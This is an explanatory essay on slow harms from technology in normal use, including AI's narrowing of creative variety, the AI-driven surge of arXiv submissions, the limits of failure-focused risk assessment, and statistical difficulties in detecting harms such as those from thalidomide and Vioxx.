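Some effects also exist only at the level of a group. A story can be dull or badly written on its own, but it is repetitive only in comparison with other stories. By measuring variety, researchers can therefore compare a tool's benefit to each user with its effect on the group.

The best-known experiment of this kind used GPT-4, which newer language models have since far surpassed. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned each writer to one of three groups. The first had no AI help, the second could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and the third could request up to five. Most writers who had the option took at least one idea. Another 600 people then rated the stories,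 at first without knowing that some writers could use AI.

The individual writers benefited. Access to one AI idea raised ratings of a story's novelty by 5.4% and of its usefulness (how suitable and publishable it seemed) by 3.7%. Access to five ideas raised novelty by 8.1% and usefulness by 9.0%. Writers who had scored low on a separate creativity test gained the most, while the most creative writers gained little. The writers did not notice the improvement, since those with AI ideas rated their own stories no higher than the others rated theirs.

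To measure variety, the researchers used software that converts texts into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared each story with the average of the others in its group. Similarity rose by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale for writers offered one idea and by 0.72 points for those offered five. The similarity scores of unaided stories spanned 8.1 points, so these increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Some later papers quote the percentages as increases in the similarity score itself, which would be a much larger effect.

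Doshi and Hauser compared the result to a social dilemma, in which each person does better but the group loses something. A writer who gave up the AI ideas would probably have written a weaker story and barely changed the collection's variety.

The experiment left open whether the stories had become more alike because of AI itself or because of how the researchers had used it. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) suspected it was how the researchers had used it. They ran one of the original prompts 30 times and got visibly similar plots, with an average similarity of 91 out of 100. They then had a model write 300 plots in the style of ten invented characters, such as a technology enthusiast from the Caribbean who liked comedy. Plots by different characters had an average similarity of 83. People who drew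 on these plots wrote stories at least as varied as those of people working alone.

This suggests that much of the loss came from giving everyone nearly the same suggestion. The comparison of plots was imperfect because the characters' plots came from a newer version of the model. But even if varied prompts solve the problem completely, someone has to supply them, and a writer who wants one good idea has little reason to check whether thousands of other people are getting the same one.

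Newer models have not removed the problem. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared many models and found their stories consistently more alike than people's. Larger models and those with more training after the initial stage produced less varied stories, and common remedies did not meaningfully help. Switching to a competitor's model may not help much either, since *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) cites evidence that different models also produce similar work. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), stories revised by chains of people got lower ratings than those revised by AI chains but were much more varied. The AI revisions mostly changed the wording and kept the plot, even though the stories seemed to become more varied with each revision.

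A shared tool does not always make a group's work more uniform. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) followed stories over repeated rounds in networks of people, of AI models, or of both. The AI networks began with the most variety and steadily lost some. The mixed networks began at about the same level as the human ones but gained variety over time and finished with the most. A single round of writing, as in the 2024 experiment, could not have detected these changes. The effect therefore depends on how people and models work together.

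All these studies used short writing tasks, and none measured whether published fiction has become less varied. But similar results have appeared in other kinds of work. Wan and Kalman cite a study of management consultants who produced more and better solutions with AI, but less varied ones. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three comparisons in which human essays added roughly two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4 essays did.

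### Estimating the crowding before release

Experiments with human writers are slow and expensive, and each covers only one model and one task. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (Azad and Baten, 2026) proposes a cheaper test that developers could run before release. It compares how alike a model's answers to a prompt are with how alike unaided people's answers are. The difference, Δ, is the extra crowding, and it is zero if people's answers are as alike as the model's.

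They then estimated what the crowding costs one writer when *X* other people use the same model:

cost = value of being distinctive × (1 − e^(−*X*Δ))

If Δ is 0.01, for example, a lone user (*X* = 0) loses none of the value of being distinctive. With 10 other users, the writer loses about 10% of that value, with 100 the loss is 63%, and with 1,000 it is nearly total. The model's output is the same in each case, so a trial with one writer could never detect this loss. A writer deciding whether to use the model may consider their own loss, but has no similar reason to consider the small extra loss that their decision imposes on everyone else.

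Azad and Baten tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on short stories, slogans for a smartphone and new uses for everyday objects. All three models gave less varied answers than people did on every task. More random sampling and a range of personalities in the prompts could bring the variety closer to the human level. This is more encouraging than another paper's finding that common remedies made no meaningful difference, although the two papers used different models, tasks and measures.

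The estimate has a large gap because it leaves out what people do with the model's suggestions. Writers may combine them, rewrite them or react against them, as they may have done in the mixed networks that gained variety. A developer can use the method to detect that a model's ideas are crowded, but not to measure how crowded the finished work will be.

### The flood of papers at arXiv

In 2026 mass adoption of AI caused trouble for arXiv, an important free online server where researchers share papers without waiting for journal peer review. About 300 volunteer moderators check that submissions meet basic standards, according to the science writer Cutts (2026) in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*.

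Monthly submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on the server's blog (Boboris, 2026). The first doubling took about eight years and the second took two. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. That month's submissions came to about 135 papers for each of the 300 moderators.

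AI tools contributed to the increase by speeding up parts of research, and some of the extra papers were surely good. But the journalist Gault (2026) reported that moderators were also seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", as well as single studies split into several papers and dense texts written by AI. As a result, good papers could wait days or weeks.

Boboris explained that before AI, one person could produce only so many independent papers, and moderators restricted the few who went far beyond that. The effort of writing had unintentionally limited the moderators' workload. Once writing took less effort, the system, which depended on volunteers, had to find another way to limit that workload. A test of an AI writing tool would have shown only that it helped a researcher finish a paper sooner.

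Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the server's editorial advisory council, blamed a "relatively small proportion" of authors for submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. If he was right, much of the burden came from a minority whom a rule could target, and less of it than it appears came from Kahn's small decisions, repeated thousands of times by ordinary researchers who each submitted slightly more.

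Starting October 1, the server temporarily limited each submitter to two papers a month. Submissions still rose about 4% from September to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

The total might have risen further without the cap, so one month of data can't show that the cap failed. But a limit on heavy submitters does little if most of the growth comes from people who submit only one or two papers. Authors can also adapt. The blogger telescoper (2026) expected large teams to take turns submitting, because the limit applied to the person who submitted a paper and not to all its authors. The October total isn't enough to distinguish these explanations or to tell whether the quality of the papers changed.

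Earlier restrictions had not stopped the growth either. In the year before the cap, the server stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science, required new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and threatened a one-year ban for submitting AI-generated junk, according to Gault. Cutts noted that several journals and conferences had also adopted caps, and that another preprint server had paused submissions indefinitely in August 2025.

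### Which of these harms could someone have calculated?

Many effects of a new technology come from flows of material or energy, such as the fuel a machine burns or the waste it leaves behind. Parson explained that these effects are easier to predict than others because chemists can often calculate the flows even for an unfamiliar machine, since new technology doesn't change the underlying chemistry. He thought most of the major successes in managing environmental and safety risks over the previous forty years had involved flows of this kind.

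Other effects depend on how people and institutions respond. For example, an engineer can calculate how much less fuel a new engine needs per mile, but cheaper driving encourages people to drive more, which can cancel up to a third of the saving. A car that uses 30% less fuel per mile might then cut total fuel use by only about 20%. Economists can measure this fairly simple response once it has happened. Predicting how smartphones will change teenagers' friendships is much harder, and any harm may become clear only after the technology has become hard to control, as Collingridge warned.

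Leaded petrol fits the distinction well. Yandell Henderson knew how much lead was in the fuel and that lead was poisonous, so he could estimate the dose in a busy street before the fuel was in general use. Chlorofluorocarbons show why Parson added a second condition. Manufacturers could measure how much gas they made, and could have used the stock equation to get a good estimate of how much was in the air, but until 1974 nobody knew that the gas destroyed ozone.

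Even a calculation about a physical flow includes a guess about behavior, because the inflow depends on how many people buy the product. Forecasters can avoid that guess by asking what would happen if everyone used it. Henderson did this for New York's traffic, and Azad and Baten did something similar for writers who share a model. Developers can use their method to estimate part of a behavioral harm in advance. But such an estimate can leave out a lot, since variety rose with use in the mixed networks.

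Anyone who expected AI to make papers easier to write could have predicted that arXiv would receive more of them, and could have worked out how many each moderator would have to check if submissions doubled. Predicting when submissions would double was much harder, because it depended on how quickly researchers adopted the tools, how strongly their employers rewarded long lists of publications, and how authors responded to each new restriction.

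## Why asking what can go wrong leaves out harms from normal use

AI writing tools sent arXiv more papers than its moderators could keep up with, even though the tools worked as their makers intended. Engineers who assess the safety of a reactor or a spacecraft usually begin by listing the ways it could fail. Doing the same for a writing tool would probably have missed the increase in papers. It would also have missed most of the deaths from American coal plants, which came from smoke the plants released while working normally.

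### Scenarios, probabilities and consequences

The best-known formal definition of risk in this field comes from two American engineering consultants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, split risk into three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each possible event gives a triplet, made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of the damage *x*. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

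R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common shortcut of multiplying probability by consequence. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of one death both average one death, but they are different risks. Instead, they added up the probabilities, starting from the most damaging scenario. Suppose a plant has a 10% chance of an accident that kills one person, a 1% chance of one that kills ten and a 0.1% chance of one that kills 100. The chance of at least 100 deaths is then 0.1%, of at least ten 1.1%, and of at least one 11.1%. These points form a risk curve when plotted on a graph. Because analysts are rarely sure of the probabilities, a full answer needs a family of curves that shows how confident they are.

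This algebra can represent slow harms. A scenario can be a gradual change, its probability can be 95%, and the damage can have several dimensions and a wide margin of uncertainty. People leave out slow harms because of how they read the first question, which Kaplan and Garrick worded as "What can happen?" and explained in parentheses as "What can go wrong?" The two questions have different answers when a technology does harm while working well.

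The probability of a major accident is often the hardest thing about it to estimate. But many slow harms are standing conditions, meaning harms that continue across a large population with no discrete start or end. These harms are almost certain to occur and nearly all the uncertainty is about their size, so refining failure rates reveals almost nothing about them.

### From initiating event to end state

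In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts begin each scenario with an initiating event, a failure or disturbance such as a burst pipe. They then draw an event tree, which branches depending on whether each safety system works or fails. For a nuclear reactor, every path ends in "either a safe recovery or reactor core damage", according to *Event tree*, a definition from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

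*Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (Boyer, 2018), a NASA overview for the offshore oil industry, uses the example of a leak of hydrazine, a toxic rocket fuel, aboard a spacecraft. The event tree branches on whether the spacecraft detects the leak, whether it isolates it, and whether the fuel damages the flight electronics or the scientific equipment. Each path ends in "OK", loss of science or loss of the spacecraft. Analysts calculate the probability of a path by multiplying the probabilities along it. If a leak occurs on one mission in 100, goes undetected one time in ten, and then destroys the electronics half the time, that path has a probability of 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5, or one in 2,000.

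The probabilities for the branches often come from fault trees, which work backward from a failure to its possible causes. A spacecraft might fail to isolate a leak because a valve sticks or because the valve controller breaks down. Engineers have records of how often valves stick, and they can use such records to estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened.

Boyer remarked that analysts build these models in "failure space", whereas designers usually think about success. His tree for the Space Shuttle's return to Earth has eight paths. Seven begin with something breaking, such as the heat shield or the landing gear, and end in the loss of the crew and vehicle. The eighth, in which everything works, ends in "success".

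A harm from normal use has no initiating event, so analysts have no reason to draw an event tree for it. If they drew one, every system would work at every branch and the path would end in "OK", so the harm would be classified as a success. Treating a path without failures as a success is sensible for a Shuttle landing, because a safe landing is nearly everything the engineers want from it, but it is a poor way to assess a coal plant, which emits smoke even when every boiler works.

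Training slides from Idaho National Laboratory, an American nuclear research center, define a hazard as "a deviation from normal conditions" or a "physically harmful" condition. Lead in petrol would qualify as physically harmful. But a gradual change in how people study or make friends fits neither part of the definition, because it isn't a physical condition and people soon regard it as normal.

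### What analysts know they have left out

Risk analysts have long known that their lists of possible accidents are incomplete. After the US government published its Reactor Safety Study in 1975, critics objected that the full list was infinite and that the dangerous accidents were the ones nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point but said it was not an argument against reactors, because any alternative would have unlisted dangers too.

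They also proposed a remedy: analysts could add a category called "other" for every scenario they had not thought of, and estimate its probability as they would for any listed scenario. The analysts would always have one piece of evidence, which is that no such scenario had happened yet, since otherwise it would already be on the list.

Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that unlisted accidents happen once every ten years or once every 1,000 years. If accidents occur at random, the chance of 50 years without one is *e*^(−5), or 0.7%, at the higher rate and *e*^(−0.05), or 95%, at the lower. Fifty years without an accident is therefore strong evidence for the lower rate. By Bayes' theorem (the standard rule for updating a probability with new evidence), the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 0.7%.

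This reasoning rests on the assumption that people would notice an unlisted accident. That assumption is fair for a reactor meltdown, but chlorofluorocarbons had a clean record for more than forty years. If observers recognize only one in 50 of the harms in question, the chance of a clean record over 50 years is 90% at the higher rate and 99.9% at the lower. Such a record then reduces the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 48%.

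Kaplan and Garrick's defense of reactors is also weaker when applied to slow harms. Every option has dangers that no one has listed, but people have usually had much longer to discover the dangers of the existing arrangement than those of its replacement.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this problem completeness uncertainty. Its *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009, revised in 2017) defines the term as uncertainty from contributors to risk that the model does not account for. Some of these contributors are unknown. Analysts know about others but leave them out because they lack a method or the resources to model them, or because they expect the effect to be negligible.

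The NRC's examples of what assessments typically leave out include the aging of the plant and "organizational factors", such as how well managers run it. These are left out because analysts either have not recognized the effects or do not agree on how to model them. So even for reactors, where the method works best, assessments typically miss some slow and social processes.

When the NRC knows about a gap, it lets a plant's operator make a deliberately pessimistic estimate to show that the missing part doesn't matter much. For unknown gaps, it relies on safety margins and recommends monitoring, feedback and corrective action. Boyer thought the method was generally good at finding combinations of component failures, but "typically ineffective" for risks from complex interactions nobody designed.

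These precautions help only with damage that someone has already decided to count. A reactor analyst who forgets about earthquakes can add them to the model as another cause of core damage. But if the analyst considers only core damage, adding more causes will not reveal a different kind of harm.

### An AI tutor in every school

Chemical engineers use a separate technique to find initiating events, the hazard and operability study. A team takes each part of a design, states what it is supposed to do, and uses guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than" to imagine how it could deviate from that. For a cooling pipe, the team might consider "no flow" and ask what could block the pipe and what would then overheat.

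Suppose a country gives every pupil an AI tutor that explains schoolwork at any hour. Its intended function is to give each pupil a correct, suitable answer and keep the pupil's data private. The guide words quickly produce a useful list:

| Guide word | Departure from the intention | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| No | The tutor does not answer | An outage just before national exams |
| More | The tutor reveals more than it should | A leak of pupils' records |
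| Less | The tutor gives only part of an explanation | Pupils learn a method with a step missing |
| Other than | The tutor gives a false or unsuitable answer | Pupils learn wrong facts or see material unfit for children |

Each of these harms starts with an event that an engineer could find in a log and fix.

Suppose none of them happens. The tutor is always available, always right and perfectly secure. Pupils find that asking it is quicker than struggling with a problem, so they ask a little sooner each term and practice less on their own. Years later, many of them can't solve problems on their own that earlier pupils could. The tutor worked as intended throughout, so no row of the table covers this harm.

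In the triplet of scenario, probability and consequence, the scenario would be that pupils practice less than they would have without the tutor. Its probability is high if the tutor is as convenient as its makers hope. The consequence is unknown. Good explanations might teach pupils more than the lost practice would have, in which case there is no harm. But if each pupil did learn a little less, these small losses would add up across many pupils to a large loss for the country.

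The guide words only partly explain why the team overlooked the pupils' missing practice. If the team had also written down that each pupil should regularly solve problems alone, the word "less" would have helped them identify it. But a team that studies a product will naturally describe what the product should do, not how much pupils should practice, which is the school's responsibility.

Even a team that thought of this kind of harm couldn't say that anything had gone wrong until somebody set a tolerance, a level of harm beyond which someone must act. An engineer knows what flow a cooling pipe needs, but few schools could say how much unaided practice a pupil needs, or how big a drop would be serious.

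### What people notice on a list

The classic experiment on this suggests that a careful reviewer may not notice what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. It had branches for the battery, starter, fuel, ignition, engine and vandalism, plus one for "all other problems". People estimated that "all other problems" would be to blame about 8% of the time.

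Other participants saw a version without the starter, ignition and vandalism branches. If they had moved those causes to "all other problems", that category's share would have risen to about 47%, but they gave it 14%. Professional mechanics made a similar mistake.

People also judged a cause to be more important when the diagram split it into two branches. A school system that listed outages, leaks and wrong answers separately but grouped all the effects on pupils under "social impact" could therefore make those effects look less important, even though it had left nothing out.

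Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons for the underestimate. People may not think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust that whoever drew the diagram included everything important. That trust would be fairly reasonable, but it would also make people less likely to look for gaps in a risk list that looks official.

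These experiments were about missing causes of any kind, and a car that won't start is not a slow harm, so they can't show that reviewers overlook slow harms in particular. But if a method leaves slow harms off a list, reviewers seem unlikely to add them.

A second line of research concerns how people judge the scenarios they do see. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group to estimate the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. An invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension, because they are only one way a suspension could happen. Yet the second group's estimates were, on average, more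 than three times as high.

According to the essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, each forecaster saw only one of the statements, so nobody could have read the shorter one as meaning a break in relations without an invasion. In *The Conjunction Effect*, many people still judged a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone, even when researchers rewarded correct answers and gave feedback. This error is much less common when a question asks about numbers of cases instead of probabilities.

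An accident makes a good story because one event causes the next, as when a hacker steals a password, copies the records of a million pupils and posts them online. Pupils gradually becoming less able to work alone has no such sequence of causes, so it may seem less likely than it is. But Tversky and Kahneman varied the amount of detail, not the speed of the harm. A vivid account of one pupil's decline could make skill loss seem too likely, and people who want a slow harm on a risk list can exploit this error just as people who worry about hackers can.

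### Asking the public about misuse and failure

A survey about AI gives more direct evidence of how a question's wording affects the harms people name. In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked 295 people in the United States to think of uses for present and future AI and pick the one they expected to bring the most drastic change. Participants then described what harm could come from misuse of that application, and what harm could come from poor performance. Three researchers sorted about a quarter of the answers into categories, and GPT-4 sorted the rest. An answer could belong to more than one category.

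| Harm named | Asked about misuse | Asked about poor performance |
|---|---|---|
| Social and psychological | 35.3% | 26.4% |
| Economic | 32.5% | 33.6% |
| Physical | 16.9% | 29.8% |
| Overreliance on AI | 9.5% | 6.8% |

When asked about misuse, participants most often named social and psychological harms, such as manipulation and false information. When asked about poor performance, they most often named economic harms, followed by physical ones. The same people answered both questions about the same application, so differences between applications can't explain the change. The wording probably explains much of it, but the misuse question came first, and some participants may have avoided repeating themselves.

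The comparison does not show that people forget slow harms when they think about failure, because its categories mix fast and slow harms. A false rumor can cause panic in an afternoon, while job losses, which the researchers counted as economic, can build up over years. Both questions were also mainly about something going wrong through bad intentions or bad performance. The researchers sometimes described the first as also covering unintended consequences, but neither question was specifically about a tool that works well for people who mean no harm.

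A later question came closer to covering harms from normal use. Participants imagined that nobody ever used AI for the task and described what would be better as a result. This time, 26.4% mentioned less dependence on technology and 20.7% mentioned learning skills and knowledge. One participant thought more people would try to learn the local language if AI did not translate for them.

About three times as many people raised dependence when they imagined a world without the application as when they imagined its misuse or failure. The gap is only suggestive, because the categories were defined somewhat differently and the question about a world without the application prompted people to find some benefit. That question still seems promising. A teacher asked how the school tutor could fail might think of outages. If asked what pupils would do without it, the teacher would probably say that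 they would work through the problem or ask a classmate, and the tutor could displace both.

Participants' ratings of the harms and benefits of not developing the application predicted their final verdict on developing it better than their ratings of the harms and benefits of developing it did. Overall, 83% were in favor of development.

### Britain's two risk lists

The British government decided to assess sudden and slow risks separately. Its National Risk Register covers acute risks, which the UK Cabinet Office described in the 2023 edition as "discrete events requiring an emergency response". For each of the 89 risks in that edition, officials wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario and assessed its likelihood and impact, looking two years ahead for malicious threats and five years for all other risks. They removed chronic risks to make the register more useful to emergency planners, and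 said the government would set up a separate process for them.

The UK Government published the resulting *Chronic Risks Analysis* in July 2025. It covers 26 long-term risks, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance, disinformation and AI. Officials explained that the "systemic and enduring nature" of these risks makes "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments less effective". Instead, they reviewed the literature, ran workshops on possible futures, and mapped how the risks could affect each other and acute risks. For example, antimicrobial resistance makes outbreaks of infectious disease more dangerous.

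This is an unusually clear official acknowledgment that a method designed for emergencies doesn't suit every risk. Separate lists let ambulance services plan for floods without reading about demographic change, and they keep slow risks from always ranking below a terrorist attack. But they also make slow and acute risks harder to compare. The AI chapter, for instance, gives neither a likelihood nor an impact score, so a minister with a limited budget could not use it to weigh AI against a risk on the acute register.

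"Chronic" also covers more than slow harms. The list includes terrorism, hostile states and animal diseases, which are lasting sources of sudden events. The AI chapter is similarly mixed, covering biased decisions, job losses, inequality and energy use along with fraud, cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons. It doesn't discuss people losing skills because they rely on AI. The closest it comes is a remark that deskilling could open some jobs to more people. A separate list for slow risks can therefore still leave out a harm like the one in the schools.

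The government updated its list of acute risks in July 2026 with the *National Risk Register 2026*. It promised a new analysis of the chronic risks before the end of the current Parliament.

### Starting from the loss instead of the failure

Some safety engineers would reply that the problem is how narrowly their methods are used, and that broader versions already exist. NASA acknowledges in its rules for probabilistic risk assessment that events that seem insignificant separately can combine to cause severe damage. According to a description of NASA's guide for managers and practitioners (2002), combinations of frequent, nearly harmless events are often more dangerous than a single rare mishap.

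This answers the complaint that the method considers only dramatic failures, but it doesn't help much with the tutor. The small events NASA considers interact within one system until something is lost. When millions of pupils each skip an exercise, that doesn't set off a chain of events or end in a disaster.

A bigger change is to start with the losses people want to avoid. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed systems-theoretic process analysis on the principle that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. Analysts first name the unacceptable losses and the conditions that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. Next they look for control actions that would be unsafe if taken, not taken, taken at the wrong time, or continued for too long or too short a time. Finally,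 they work out why each unsafe action might occur.

For the school tutor, the loss could be that pupils leave school unable to solve problems alone. The tutor controls how much help a pupil gets, the teacher sets the work, and the education ministry decides what to buy. Giving a complete solution is an unsafe action if the pupil could have managed with a hint. The diagram would also show that the teacher gets misleading feedback, because marks for homework done with the tutor go up while pupils' unaided ability goes down. An analyst could find all this without assuming any fault in the software.

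Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues tested whether such methods could find social harms from AI. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), they applied systems-theoretic analysis and an older method, failure mode and effects analysis, to text-to-image systems. They examined how training data was prepared, how the image model was combined with other models, and how the finished product was used. Neither method was designed for social or ethical risks, but both revealed some, largely because the researchers studied how people, teams and models interacted as well as the model itself. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani and two colleagues adapted the systems-theoretic method for AI more generally and argued that it can detect hazards that build up from separate small problems.

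These are demonstrations by researchers who were already looking for social harms. They show that the methods can accommodate such harms, but not that an ordinary engineering team would find them or that the harms found would turn out to be real. The first step depends heavily on who takes part. A team with no teachers might list lost data and money but not think of lost practice. The analysis identifies unsafe actions and their possible causes, but doesn't estimate how much harm they would do.

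Others have tried to adapt probabilistic risk assessment itself. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) starts with features of an AI system, such as its capabilities and knowledge, and traces how each could harm society or the natural world. Assessors assign each path a likelihood band and a severity band, and record their evidence and assumptions. Assessors can include effects of normal use because they don't need to begin with a component failure.

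This removes the need for an initiating event, which was the first obstacle, but the size of the harm is still uncertain. An assessor could put "pupils practice less" in a high likelihood band almost immediately. To choose the severity band, someone would need to measure what pupils can do without the tutor, ideally starting before the schools introduce it.

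## Why slow and common harms are hard to detect and attribute

To find out whether an AI tutor has weakened pupils' skills, a school system needs to know how well the same pupils would have done without it. Similarly, some people who fall ill after using a new product would have fallen ill anyway, so doctors and regulators can't tell much from the number of cases until they compare it with the number expected at the background rate.

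### Counting against the background rate

Suppose 10,000 people use a product that makes a rare disease fifty times as common. The disease normally affects 1 person in 100,000, so a group this size would have on average 0.1 cases without the product and about five with it.

Now suppose another 10,000 people use a product that increases by 20% the risk of a disease that normally affects 1 person in 100. Investigators would expect 100 cases and find about 120. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the count varies by chance, is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so the excess of 20 cases is about two standard deviations.

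| | Rare disease | Common disease |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cases | 0.1 | 100 |
| Cases found | 5 | 120 |
| Extra victims | 4.9 | 20 |
| Probability of at least this many cases by chance | About 1 in 13 million | About 1 in 40 |

The common disease has four times as many extra cases as the rare one, but the evidence that the product caused them is far weaker. If researchers checked a harmless product against 40 common diseases, they would expect to find about one excess this large by chance.

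Studying more people reduces the role of chance. Among 1 million users there would be 12,000 cases of the common disease instead of 10,000, an excess of 20 standard deviations. But if the users were somewhat older than average, they might have had 12,000 cases without the product. The finding for the rare disease is much less sensitive to such errors. Even if its true background rate were twice as high as investigators thought, five or more cases would occur by chance in only about one in 440,000 such studies.

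A low background rate also makes new harms more surprising. Kates observed that success against common infections had made outbreaks of new ones more startling.

Investigators can estimate in advance how many people they need in each of two groups:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates in the two groups, while *z*₁ and *z*₂ depend on the risks investigators accept of raising a false alarm and of missing a real difference. Investigators commonly accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which makes (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² about 7.85. They would then need about 43,000 people in each group to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 1.2%. Halving the difference roughly quadruples that number.

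### Thalidomide and Vioxx

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, the drug reached 46 countries and was advertised as completely safe until late 1961. If a woman took it during a window of about two weeks in early pregnancy, it could stop her baby's arms and legs from forming. Many of the affected babies had phocomelia, in which the hands or feet grow close to the trunk. The condition is otherwise extremely rare. In 2011 Eva Bermejo-Sánchez and colleagues counted 141 cases in about 23 million births.

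Even with such a distinctive injury, doctors took about four years to identify the cause. Reports of malformed newborns began in 1959, according to *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*. Doctors suspected genes, pollution and nuclear radiation before the German physician Widukind Lenz linked the malformations to thalidomide in November 1961, as *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)* recounts. William McBride suggested the same link in Australia. Germany and several other countries took the drug off the market in 1961 and 1962, by which time about 10,000 affected children had been born, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*.

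The low background rate made it obvious that something was wrong, but it didn't reveal the cause. Mothers had taken the pills months before giving birth. The drug had different names in different countries, and doctors handed out free samples, so nobody had a full list of the women who had taken it.

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, raised the rate of heart attacks. American regulators approved it in May 1999. Many users were older people with arthritis, a group in which heart attacks are common even without the drug.

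In June 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration received the results of a trial called VIGOR. It had compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*. About 0.5% of the patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. But the trial had no placebo group, so either rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The researchers favored the second explanation. Warnings appeared on the label only in April 2002, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*

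The APPROVe trial, which was testing whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel, provided the missing comparison with a placebo. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that, among 2,586 patients, 46 on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had heart attacks, strokes or similar events. If the drug had no effect, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in 40. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, after more than five years on the market.

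These two drugs fit the arithmetic less neatly than textbook accounts suggest. Thalidomide stayed on sale for about four years, not much less than rofecoxib. Statistics explain only part of the delay over rofecoxib, because regulators had seen a fivefold difference in heart attacks within 13 months of approving it but did not agree on what the difference meant.

Still, doctors were unlikely to identify the problem from their own patients. Most drug safety systems rely on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects, and few people would suspect a painkiller when a 74-year-old has a heart attack. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) tested whether British family doctors' records could have revealed the risk sooner. They identified 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first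 heart attack, stroke or heart failure. When they compared these patients with similar users who had no such event, a clear association appeared three years after launch. When they compared each patient's use of the drug just before the event with that patient's earlier use, the association appeared after two years.

The researchers knew which drug and which illness to examine, whereas a regulator screening thousands of combinations would also find many false alarms. The two methods also gave different estimates of the increase in risk over the full period, 18% from comparing different patients and 83% from comparing patients with their earlier selves. The second method can exaggerate the risk when prescriptions are rising, because people are then more likely to be taking the drug later, whether or not it harms them.

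Estimates of the total harm vary even more. Moslemzadeh and colleagues applied the excess in APPROVe, 16 events per 1,000 patients, to more than 80 million users and suggested that rofecoxib might have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. Their estimate is probably too high, since many people took the drug only briefly. In 2005, David Graham of the Food and Drug Administration and his colleagues estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

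### Delay, universal use and changing ideas of normal

When a harm takes years to appear, an early count can miss most of it. Cigarette smoking per adult in the United States peaked in the early 1960s, but the lung cancer death rate among American men kept rising until about 1990.

Rapid adoption makes this problem worse because most users are recent. If the number of users doubles every two years and nobody stops, only about one user in 1,000 has used the product for 20 years. A survey of current users would find almost no cases of a harm that takes that long to appear. By the time the harm is visible, the product may also have changed so much that the results apply to a version nobody uses anymore.

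Widespread adoption also removes the people investigators need for comparison. The physicians who studied leaded petrol in the 1920s compared two groups of drivers, but both groups breathed the same city air. Once nearly everyone uses a technology, the few who don't are likely to differ from users in age, income or health.

The technology may affect non-users too. Suppose 10% of teenagers were lonely before a new app arrived. Afterward, 15% of its users are lonely, and so are 13% of non-users, because their friends now spend evenings online. A survey comparing users with non-users would find a difference of only 2 percentage points, although loneliness rose by 5 points among users and 3 among non-users.

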